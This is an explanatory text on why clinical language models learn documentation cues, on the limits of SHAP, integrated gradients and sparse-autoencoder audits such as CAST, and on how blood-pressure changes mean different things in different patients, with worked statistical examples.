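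The result of this check depends on which action counts as the first sign of suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics barely changed the AUROC. Excluding those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test for poor circulation, reduced it to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis, though AUPRC rose to 0.38. Doctors may order lactate when they first become worried, so the stricter cut-off leaves the model with less data that reflects their concern.

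### When the timing of a test predicts the outcome

The timing of tests also reflects clinicians' worry. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, reports that the time of day a doctor orders a lab test predicts death, sometimes better than the test result does. Hospitals take routine blood samples in the early morning to have results ready for ward rounds, so a sample taken at another time suggests that someone was concerned.

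The amount of data in a patient's record is also a cue. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those in anesthesia risk class IV had lab results on about five times as many days as those in class I.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much a model relied on such cues. The model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have creatinine measured in the morning as part of a large set of tests, while those who need closer monitoring may also have it measured at other times, often with fewer tests.

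The data came from 703,782 US veterans and included no free-text notes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of recurrent network and five random seeds for each. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The 15 versions did about equally well on ordinary test data, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on AUPRC adjusted for how common the outcome is.

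The researchers then shifted each patient's timeline in the test data by a fixed number of hours, so a morning sample could appear to come from the evening. In a second version, they also removed all blood tests outside the small set. Neither change affects the patient's kidneys, so predictions based only on physiology should have stayed about the same. Instead, the scores fell and the differences between copies grew. Two copies identical except for their seed were affected very differently, and the alerts that switched on or off were mostly for different patients or times.

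We would expect some of this fall from any good model because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contain information about the patient. But that doesn't explain why copies with the same design and training data reacted so differently. A version trained without the time of day also scored just as well on ordinary test data, so the model could have done without that cue.

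The same study found a similar pattern in 100 fine-tuned BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, but much more on most of the harder tests, which included added negations and misspellings. Two hospitals could therefore fine-tune BioClinicalBERT on the same notes and get models that have the same AUROC but rely on different cues, so a finding about one model may not apply to the other.

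### SHAP and integrated gradients

To find out which words a model relied on, researchers often use attribution, which gives each word a score for its contribution to one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For word $i$ in a note whose words form the set $F$, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

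Here $S$ is any set of the other words, $|S|$ is the number of words in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the words in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when word $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the words could be revealed. The SHAP values of all the words add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the note and its average prediction.

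A 20-word note has more than a million subsets of words, so programs only sample them. They usually mask a word to treat it as unknown.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs far fewer runs of the model:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $F$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a neutral baseline, which for text is usually a set of all-zero embeddings. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real note. At each point the method measures how sensitive the output is to entry $i$ of the input, then averages the results. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding. In practice 20 to 300 steps are enough, and the intensive-care study that highlighted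 "poor prognosis" used 25. The scores again add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the note and for the baseline.

### Why a highlighted word is not enough

Because these scores have to add up, they spread the effect of a combination of words over the individual words. The earlier formula for a fall in blood pressure and a new drug shows the problem. In the combining model below, a fall in blood pressure alone raises the log-odds by 1.2 and the drug alone by 0.3, but the two together raise them by only 0.5, because the drug makes the fall less alarming. The other model simply adds the two effects, 0.7 for the fall and −0.2 for the drug.

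| | Combining model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds added by the fall alone | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Log-odds added by the drug alone | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Log-odds added by both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of the fall, in a note with both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| SHAP value of the drug, in a note with both | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the combining model, revealing the fall first adds 1.2 and revealing it after the drug adds 0.2, so the fall's SHAP value is the average, 0.7. The adding model has the same SHAP values for this note, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers too. A reader could not tell the two models apart from the highlighted words alone, even though their scores for a patient with a fall and no new drug would be very different.

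Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show how the inputs interact or what logic the network follows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the same criticism of SHAP, whose values are easy to interpret for an additive model but much harder to interpret for any other.

Some explanation methods score pairs of words, and *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies one of them to language models. In the simplest case, the score is the output with both words, minus the output with each word alone, plus the output with neither. For the combining model this is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 0, or −1.0, and for the adding model it is 0. But a passage of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs, and clinical studies usually report only scores for single words.

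Transformers can't be perfectly additive. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that no single-layer transformer can give every word a fixed score and output the total for passages of every length. The proof uses a passage of one repeated word. Each repetition changes the total in an additive model, but attention takes a weighted average, which stays the same however many identical values it includes. Not being additive doesn't mean that a transformer combines clinical facts. FastText also averages its words, so it isn't additive in this sense either, yet it can't connect a fall in blood pressure to a drug.

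### Explanations that disagree

Attribution methods also disagree about which words matter. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five of them to one model and measured the overlap between each pair's selected words, defined as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. SHAP's overlap averaged 0.31 with LIME, which masks random words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and 0.19 with a method based on attention. If each list had ten words, SHAP would share about four or five with LIME and about three with the attention method. The texts were abstracts of medical papers, which are tidier than hospital notes.

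Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, tested LIME on a ModernBERT fine-tuned on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was longer than the median. When they deleted the ten words that LIME ranked highest, one at a time, the first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, but those after the third or fourth changed little. So most of the words in a typical "top ten" list may be irrelevant to the prediction.

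Those lists also contained underscores, numbers and words such as "and", "Your" and "no". After Miok and colleagues removed them, more medical words such as "blood" and "ureteral" remained. But "no" may be the most important word in a sentence that rules out an infection. *A Multimodal Transformer* (2022), a study of death in hospital, similarly set aside common words such as "year" and "with" before interpreting its top 20. Published lists of important words may therefore look medically sensible partly because researchers removed the words that didn't fit.

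LIME and SHAP both depend on a model's predictions for text with missing words. In another test, Miok and colleagues wrote a realistic note about a patient with chest pain and masked random words in 500 copies. The model gave 86 copies more than a 75 percent chance of a long stay, although some of those were close to nonsense. The researchers consider this a fundamental flaw in such methods. But they don't report the model's prediction for the intact note, so it isn't clear how much the missing words should have changed it.

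### AuditBERT-Discharge

Cho and colleagues used SHAP both to explain a model and to change it. Their system, AuditBERT-Discharge, uses notes from 1,956 elective spine surgery encounters at one academic hospital, 438 of which ended in discharge the day after surgery. They first fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, computed SHAP values on the training notes, and found that the model relied on the terms "discharge" and "dc".

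They then masked every word that had a high average SHAP value and was also on a prepared list of discharge-related terms, and trained an otherwise identical model on the masked notes. Because of the list, the audit could only remove cues the researchers already suspected. In their example, masking removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and the remaining words still reveal the surgeon's forecast.

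These are the results, with two other models for comparison:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT before the audit | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| BioClinicalBERT after the audit | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.112 |
| Boosted trees on structured data | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

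The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and ranking. Ranking became slightly worse after the audit, so the better Brier score probably reflects better calibration. Cho and colleagues conclude that the audited model relies less on discharge language and makes more cautious predictions. They give no confidence intervals. If a fifth of the encounters were in the test set, about 88 of them were next-day discharges, and the audited model missed about ten more of these than the original did.

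A simpler explanation for the caution is that the retrained model may have learned to treat the mask itself as a sign of discharge. Cho and colleagues masked words such as "discharge" and "tomorrow" only in the training notes, where masks were probably more common for patients who went home the next day. The test notes contained no masks, so the model would have predicted lower probabilities, found fewer of the discharges and made fewer false alarms, as it did. Lower probabilities would also have improved calibration if the original model was overconfident.

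Cho and colleagues mention that masks could become a signal, and that they did not try masking random words for comparison. The test also does not show directly that the audited model's predictions no longer depend on "discharge", because they did not remove the word from the test notes to see whether the predictions changed. They do report that the word's SHAP values fell after retraining.

The rule for choosing notes may have created some of the problem. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, which was also the day before discharge. For longer stays, they dropped any note written on or after the day before discharge. If a patient left on the fourth day after surgery, a note from the third day with "home tomorrow" was excluded, while notes from the first and second days could stay. "Tomorrow" would therefore identify next-day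 discharges much better than it could on a real ward. Notes written after the day of surgery would also leak the outcome, because a note from the second day shows that the patient had not gone home on the first.

Elsewhere, however, Cho and colleagues say the input included only notes from the day of surgery. If they applied that limit to everyone, neither problem arises, and the model's reliance on "dc" reflects surgeons' plans. Readers need to know which description is right to interpret the AUROC of 0.88, especially since BioClinicalBERT scored only 0.56 in the same team's other discharge study, where it had much less training.

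Boosted trees that used no notes did best, relying mainly on procedure codes and demographics. Knowing which operation a patient had may help this prediction more than anything the model extracted from the text.

### Sparse autoencoders

SHAP assigns scores to words, but a contextual model works with vectors, and one entry of a vector rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a meaning that people can recognise. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

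$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

The vector $h$ comes from one layer of the language model, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from those features. $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned, while $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually from the passages that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that such features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

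### CAST

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse autoencoders to remove documentation cues from inside the model. Their method, CAST, uses discharge notes in MIMIC-IV to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The dataset has 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients, and about 1,830 of the notes are for patients who died within those 30 days. It excludes patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice.

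Mu and Chen trained autoencoders with 8,192 features, 64 of them active for each token, on vectors from the Alsentzer model and from Clinical Longformer. They then used a generative model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe what each feature represented, based on the ten passages that activated it most. They ran this step three times and marked a feature for removal only if all three runs classified it as an artifact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. These included features for line breaks, tick boxes, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC, which would not appear in a working hospital's records.

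During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts these features from each token's vector:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in A} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

$A$ is the set of artifact features, $z_{t,j}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at token $t$, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction in the vector. The rest of the vector stays the same, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Training updates only the layers above this point.

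Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler remedy, deleting the artifacts from the text beforehand. These are the results for their most basic autoencoder:

| Encoder and layer | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: text deleted | AUROC: CAST | AUPRC: ordinary | AUPRC: text deleted | AUPRC: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsentzer model, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
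| Alsentzer model, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Clinical Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 |

CAST beat ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four settings. Deleting text did almost as well in the first row but lowered AUROC in the other three. Mu and Chen also tried a second type of autoencoder, and across both types they tested eight differences from ordinary fine-tuning. The gain in AUROC was statistically significant in four of these tests, and the gain in AUPRC was significant in none.

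All runs used the same random seed, so the tests don't show how much the scores would vary with a different seed. Other training choices had effects of similar size. With ordinary fine-tuning, the Alsentzer model scored 0.842 when the researchers trained all the layers above the fourth and 0.832 when they trained only the last layer.

All the models were badly calibrated, although Mu and Chen also emphasise better calibration. About 3.6 percent of the test patients died, so predicting 3.6 percent for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.035. The best CAST model did worse, scoring 0.051, and ordinary fine-tuning of the Alsentzer model scored 0.091 at layer 11. This is probably because training weighted each death about 26 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes predicted risks up. Standard recalibration after training might remove most of the difference.

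The strongest support for CAST comes from a controlled comparison on the Alsentzer model. Blocking artifact features improved AUPRC and F1, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features reduced both. This suggests that the improvement depends on which features are blocked, not only on removing information. The models also kept most of their accuracy on MIMIC-III, where AUROC at layer 11 was 0.826 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.842 for CAST. But those notes come from the same Boston hospital, so the result can't show whether CAST removes cues that would fail elsewhere.

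### What the top features look like

To see what the model relied on, Mu and Chen scored each feature's contribution to a prediction:

$$A_j(x) = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\big(\nabla_t s(x) \cdot d_j\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the log-odds of death for note $x$, and $\nabla_t s(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the vector at token $t$. The score approximates how much the log-odds would fall if feature $j$ were removed. On 30 notes, it ranked features almost exactly as actually removing them did, but its estimates of the change in log-odds were off by 38 percent on average. Like SHAP, it scores features one at a time and doesn't show how they combine.

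These are some of the features with the largest average scores for the Alsentzer model. They come from different autoencoders:

| Feature, as the generative model described it | Average score | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen on examination | +0.21 | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" |
| Palliative-care services | +0.18 | "second round of palliative chemo" |
| Worsening or new symptoms | +0.15 | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" |
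| Improvement of clinical conditions | +0.09 | "has improved since admission" |
| Walks independently | −0.29 | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" |
| Presence or absence of major procedures | −0.12 | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" |

Mu and Chen describe the features that raise predicted risk as clinically plausible, but two of those in the table, a soft abdomen and improvement, are reassuring findings. Their main list of top features leaves out the soft abdomen, although its score is higher than any positive score on that list. The soft abdomen's score may be high because "soft, nt, nd" belongs to a style of note that doctors write for sicker patients.

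The "worsening symptoms" feature appears on the main list as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. But the text that activates it mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and reads like standard discharge advice about when to call the doctor. If so, the audit kept a feature that responds to template text but is named after a disease. The last feature in the table responds to what looks like a section heading.

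Walking independently is an important fact about a patient, but the text that activates the feature is a standard field in this hospital's notes. Notes from a hospital that records the same fact as "gets around fine without help" might not activate it.

A sparse autoencoder could provide direct evidence that a model combines facts. Each token's vector includes information from the tokens around it, so a feature could be active only when a fall in blood pressure follows a new drug. None of the top features combines facts in this way, and most seem to respond to a single phrase or topic. However, a feature for a rare combination might have too low an average score to rank among the top features.

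### Is "palliative care" a fact about the patient?

The phrase "second round of palliative chemo" reflects a fact about the illness (the patient has cancer that doctors don't expect to cure), a doctor's judgment that a cure is unlikely, and a decision to give treatment to relieve symptoms or extend life. The feature's score doesn't show which of these made the phrase useful for predicting death.

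The difference would matter if practice changed. Suppose a hospital began offering palliative care at diagnosis to everyone with advanced cancer. The patients would be no sicker than before, but "palliative" would appear in the notes of people who may live for years. A model that relied on the word would overestimate their risk. A model that relied on evidence of how far the cancer had spread would be much less affected.

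Whether the cue is acceptable also depends on what the prediction is for. A hospital can reasonably use it to decide which discharged patients need a phone call within a week. It is less useful for finding patients who should be offered palliative care, because it mostly identifies those whose doctors have already thought of offering it.

### Detecting a change in the notes

Models can perform very differently from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the first Epic Sepsis Model had AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 in external validation. Differences in patients, sepsis definitions and record-keeping could all contribute to that range.

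With free text, it is hard even to describe how two sets of notes differ. In *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) built a benchmark by creating artificial differences between sets of real notes, so that they knew the right answer. Their method, SIReNs, explains a difference by selecting representative notes from each set. It worked well for obvious differences in yes-or-no features but had trouble with subtler ones. For features that vary continuously, it did much worse than a reference method that was given the answer.

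A new heading in every note would probably be easy to detect this way. It would be harder to notice that doctors had gradually become more willing to write "poor prognosis", but this change could do more harm to a model that relies on the phrase. Vaez-Ghaemi and colleagues compare sets of notes, not models, so a hospital would still have to find out whether its own model uses the text that changed.

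## Why a change in blood pressure means different things in different patients

In a blood pressure reading of 98/60, the systolic pressure of 98 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) is the peak during a heartbeat, and the diastolic pressure of 60 is the low point between beats. Intensive-care doctors often use the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over the whole beat, which is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between the two. For 98/60, the MAP is about 73 mmHg. Doctors can't tell from the MAP alone whether the patient is in danger.

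### Falls in sepsis and bleeding

In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, so the pressure falls and organs may get too little blood. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) recommend an initial mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 65 mm Hg for adults in septic shock and suggest a range of 60 to 65 for those aged 65 or older. They also suggest measuring lactate, and list mottled skin and an altered mental state among the signs of unstable shock. A MAP of 73 is more worrying in a confused patient with a fever and high lactate than in someone who feels well.

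The meaning of a reading also depends on the patient's usual pressure. *S3 guideline on sepsis* describes a trial that compared MAP targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg in septic shock. Deaths within 28 days were similar, at 34.0 and 36.6 percent, and the higher target caused more heart rhythm problems. But among patients who already had high blood pressure, those with the higher target needed less kidney replacement therapy. A doctor who sees "usually 160s" in the earlier triage note might therefore treat the same reading differently.

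Doctors may deliberately leave a bleeding patient's blood pressure low. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* recommends a systolic pressure of 80–90, or a MAP of 50–60, until doctors have stopped the major bleeding. If the patient also has a severe brain injury, the recommended MAP is at least 80, so a MAP of 55 that would be on target without the brain injury is far too low.

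The blood pressure that signals danger also depends on age. *The 2023 WSES guidelines on the management of trauma* cites a study of blunt injuries in which mortality rose significantly below a systolic pressure of 110 in patients aged 65 or older, but only below 95 in those aged 17 to 35. A systolic pressure of 100 is therefore in the higher-mortality range for the older group but not for the younger one.

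### Falls that doctors cause

When a patient's pressure is dangerously high, doctors lower it deliberately, but not too fast. The *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones et al., 2025) defines a hypertensive emergency as a pressure above 180/120 with new organ damage. In most such patients, it recommends lowering the systolic pressure by no more than 25 percent in the first hour, then to below 160/100 over the next two to six hours. After years of high pressure, the body may no longer keep blood flowing to the organs when the pressure drops quickly.

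If a patient arrives with a systolic pressure of 220, a 25 percent cut brings it to 165. A reading of 115 after an hour would usually be a serious overshoot. But if the patient has a tear in the wall of the aorta, 115 meets the target, which is then below 120 within the first hour. A model would need the starting pressure, the time between the readings and the diagnosis to interpret the fall.

Treatment also depends on whether the patient has organ damage. A patient with severe hypertension but no organ damage should get oral drugs as an outpatient, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*. *Hypertensive crisis in the critically ill* reports that European guidelines set the diastolic limit at 110 and American ones at 120, so clinical notes from different countries may use different cut-offs.

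Even when blood pressure falls just after a patient takes a drug, the drug may not be the cause. Jones and colleagues report that severe hypertension without symptoms comes down without drugs in 40 to 50 percent of hospital patients. They advise against extra doses of blood pressure drugs in patients who are in hospital for other reasons and have no organ damage, because observational studies link those doses to more deaths, kidney injury and longer stays. Part of that link may be because sicker patients are more likely to get the extra doses.

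Dialysis can also lower blood pressure, because it removes fluid from the blood. The timing of the session, the amount of fluid removed and how quickly the pressure recovers help doctors distinguish this drop from one caused by infection or bleeding.

### Rises in pregnancy

Blood pressure normally drops by about 10 percent in early pregnancy, is lowest in the second trimester and returns to its earlier level by the end of the third. A rise from 110/70 at 20 weeks to 120/78 at 38 weeks may therefore be normal. Two readings of at least 140/90, taken four or more hours apart, count as hypertension, and the diagnosis then depends on the rest of the record. Jones and colleagues classify it as chronic hypertension if it began before 20 weeks and as gestational hypertension if it began later without signs of organ trouble. If the patient has protein in her urine, a low platelet count, a new headache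 that medication doesn't relieve or another sign of organ trouble, it is pre-eclampsia, which can lead to seizures.

Pregnancy also makes treatment more urgent. A pregnant woman with a confirmed pressure of 165/112 should get drugs that bring it below 160/110 within 30 to 60 minutes. The same reading in an adult who isn't pregnant is below the American threshold for severe hypertension.

### A reversal in a stroke trial

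These cases show only that doctors use different limits for different patients. *Intensive Ambulance-Delivered Blood-Pressure Reduction in Hyperacute Stroke* (2024), a randomised trial by Li, Lin and colleagues, found that the same change in pressure can help some patients and harm others. The patients had a suspected stroke and a systolic pressure of at least 150. Ambulance crews in China gave half of them a drug to lower the pressure to 130–140 straight away, and the others got usual care.

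A stroke can come from a burst vessel (haemorrhagic) or a blocked one (ischaemic). These are the odds ratios for a poor recovery with early treatment, where a value above 1 means that treatment did harm:

| Patients | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhagic stroke | 0.75 | 0.60–0.92 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 1.30 | 1.06–1.60 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.87–1.15 |

Lowering the pressure helped one group and harmed the other. The groups were of similar size (46.5 percent of patients had a haemorrhage), so the effects cancelled, and *2025 update to European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on blood pressure management* reports an average of exactly 1.00, meaning no overall effect, for all 2,303 patients. *Blood Pressure Management Pre- and Post-Reperfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between the groups, so chance is an unlikely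 explanation.

According to *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline*, American doctors should now lower systolic pressure to between 130 and 140 mmHg after many brain haemorrhages, but lowering it below 140 mmHg after a successful clot removal is harmful.

The ambulance crews couldn't know which kind of stroke a patient had, because finding out requires a brain scan. A language model given only the ambulance note would lack the same information, however well it handled context.

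### Interactions and a worked example

In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one fact depends on another. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a fall in blood pressure doubles the risk of death in two groups, from 5 to 10 percent in one and from 20 to 40 percent in the other. There is no interaction on the ratio scale, but there is one on the absolute scale, because the fall adds 5 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. If the fall raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other, there is an interaction on all the usual scales, including log-odds.

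In this invented example, 80 percent of a hospital's patients are in group A, where a drop in blood pressure usually means something is wrong. The other 20 percent, group B, have just started treatment for severe hypertension, so a drop usually means the treatment is working. Blood pressure drops in 30 percent of the patients in each group.

| Group | Risk with a fall | Risk without a fall | AUROC of a fall alone |
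|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%) | 15% | 5% | 0.64 |
| B (20%) | 4% | 12% | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 12.8% | 6.4% | 0.59 |

The pooled risk, a weighted average of the two groups, is $0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 4 = 12.8$ with a fall in blood pressure and $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 12 = 6.4$ without one. A fall therefore appears to double everyone's risk, but in group B the risk with a fall is only a third of the risk without one.

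For a yes-or-no marker, AUROC has a simple formula, because a tie between two patients counts as half a correct ranking:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + s - u)$$

Here $s$ is the share of patients with the outcome who had a fall in blood pressure, and $u$ is the share of the others who had one. In group A these are 56 and 28 percent, which gives 0.64. In group B they are 12.5 and 32 percent, which gives 0.40, so ranking patients by whether they had a fall is worse than ranking them at random. A hospital that checked only the overall figure of 0.59 would conclude that the marker is weak but useful.

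### Why adding up words fails here

Telling the model which group each patient is in does not help if it can only add. In the additive formula for word counts, a fall has a single weight, which can be positive or negative but not both. Fitting logistic regression to this hospital, with one input for the fall and one for the group, gives these risks:

| Patients | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
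| A, fall | 15% | 12.3% |
| A, no fall | 5% | 6.1% |
| B, fall | 4% | 14.7% |
| B, no fall | 12% | 7.4% |

The additive model assigns the highest risk to the safest patients, those in group B whose blood pressure falls. It has learned that a fall in blood pressure predicts higher risk and that being in group B predicts slightly higher risk, so it adds the two effects.

A product term fixes this. With $f = 1$ for a fall and $g = 1$ for group B, the correct log-odds are

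$$-2.94 + 1.21f + 0.95g - 2.40fg$$

A fall in blood pressure now adds 1.21 in group A and subtracts 1.19 in group B. In group B, a fifth of the patients, the AUROC rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the model goes from misleading to useful. The overall AUROC rises only from 0.61 to 0.65. This overall gain is about the size of BioClinicalBERT's usual lead over word counts, or slightly larger, though that lead may still have the other causes discussed earlier.

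As noted earlier, a word-count model can get the product term from a hand-made feature or from decision trees. With real notes it may not need the term, because clinicians often write down what a change means. A doctor may write "BP now at goal" after an intended fall and "hypotensive, ?sepsis" after a dangerous one. Although a fall in pressure means different things in these patients, the words "goal" and "sepsis" don't change meaning, so the model can give them opposite weights and get the right answer by simple addition. The interaction matters most when the note gives only numbers, or when the clinician has missed the connection.

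### What a transformer would need

A transformer's feed-forward network can contain a unit that is active only when two facts are both present. If that unit had a weight of −2.40, the model would reproduce the reversal, but it needs suitable notes and training data to learn this.

The model can use a drug to interpret a fall in blood pressure only if both appear in the same window of text. It can't if the drug is in another chunk or only in the hospital's prescription database. Joining structured data to the text would help with a missing prescription, but it wouldn't have helped in the stroke trial, because the deciding fact didn't exist yet.

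The model also needs to represent the pressure in a usable form. BioClinicalBERT splits readings into separate tokens, and in the cases above it must compare those tokens with each other and with limits that depend on age, diagnosis or week of pregnancy. Descriptions in words can make this easier because the note's writer has already done part of the interpretation. Scroggins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Signs and Symptoms of Hypertensive Disorders in Pregnancy from Clinical Notes*, found that notes often described raised pressure without giving a number. One of their examples calls readings in the "130s/90s" mildly elevated.

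Scroggins and colleagues trained several models on 500 notes to detect such statements. Boosted trees reached an F1 of 0.87 for raised blood pressure, and a ClinicalBERT model reached 0.80. With so few notes, the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained transformer could do. The models also only had to find mentions of high blood pressure, which is much easier than working out what it means for a particular patient.

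Finally, the training data must include enough patients in group B. Of 10,000 patients in the invented hospital, 600 would be in group B with a fall in blood pressure, and 24 of those would have the outcome. A sample of 200 notes, about as many as Cho and colleagues used to fine-tune BioClinicalBERT in their first discharge study, would include only 12 such patients, probably none with the outcome. The model would have almost no evidence that a fall means something different in group B.

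Real notes provide even less evidence for each wording, because they identify group B in many ways, such as "amlodipine", "labetalol" or "restarted home BP meds". Pretraining may help, as with "obtunded" and "unresponsive", if it has given these drug names similar vectors.

### Treatment changes what the data show

Hospital staff treat drops in blood pressure as well as recording them. Suppose that patients without a drop have a 5 percent risk of death, and that a drop raises the risk to 20 percent if untreated and 6 percent if treated. If staff treat 90 percent of drops, the recorded risk after a drop is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 20 = 7.4$ percent. A model trained on these records learns that a drop is only slightly dangerous.

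That forecast is correct for this hospital as long as its staff keep treating falls in blood pressure. It becomes dangerous if they take the low score as a reason not to treat. It would also be wrong at a hospital where staff treat only half of the falls, because the risk there would be 13 percent. The patients' bodies respond the same way at both hospitals, and only the care differs. A model that combined every fact in the note would still make this mistake if it had learned from the first hospital's outcomes.

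Randomised trials such as the stroke study avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. BioClinicalBERT was trained on records from ordinary care, where doctors choose whom to treat.

### Results from blood pressure models

Two studies from 2025 evaluated blood pressure models across groups of patients and hospitals. Both used structured data, such as measurements and drug records, not clinical notes, so they show how hard the problem is but not how BioClinicalBERT would perform on it.

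In *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025) used 23,356 stays from MIMIC-III to predict whether intensive-care doctors would start catecholamines in the next 15 minutes. These drugs raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat. The team's boosted trees received two hours of mean arterial pressure (MAP) readings along with the patient's age, other illnesses and current treatments. The AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.686 for a model that used only the latest MAP.

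In half of the cases, the last MAP in those two hours was 67 or higher, above the usual threshold of 65, so doctors did not simply follow the threshold. Koebe and colleagues suggest that trends, the patient's history and clinical judgment also influenced the decision. This supports the view that context matters, but the model was predicting what doctors would do, which is not always what the patient needed.

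The model did worse in patients who were already receiving certain treatments:

| Treatment in the previous two hours | AUROC with it | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids | 0.808 | 0.903 |
| Antibiotics | 0.779 | 0.831 |
| Drugs for heart rhythm | 0.751 | 0.823 |
| Muscle-paralysing drugs | 0.669 | 0.819 |

In patients given muscle-paralysing drugs, the model's alarm threshold was almost useless because it flagged 99 percent of the periods before catecholamines started but also 96 percent of other periods. By contrast, the model's AUROC differed little between men (0.829) and women (0.809).

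Koebe and colleagues attribute the lower scores to more severe illness and more complicated physiology, which can hide a downward trend. The scores could also be lower because nearly all patients who need muscle-paralysing drugs are very sick, so there is less difference in risk for a model to detect. Neither explanation requires a reversal. The study doesn't report whether low pressure changed the prediction by a different amount in treated patients than in untreated ones, which would be an interaction. The trees received both the treatments and the pressure as inputs and could have combined them, but this wasn't enough to make the model perform equally well in every group.

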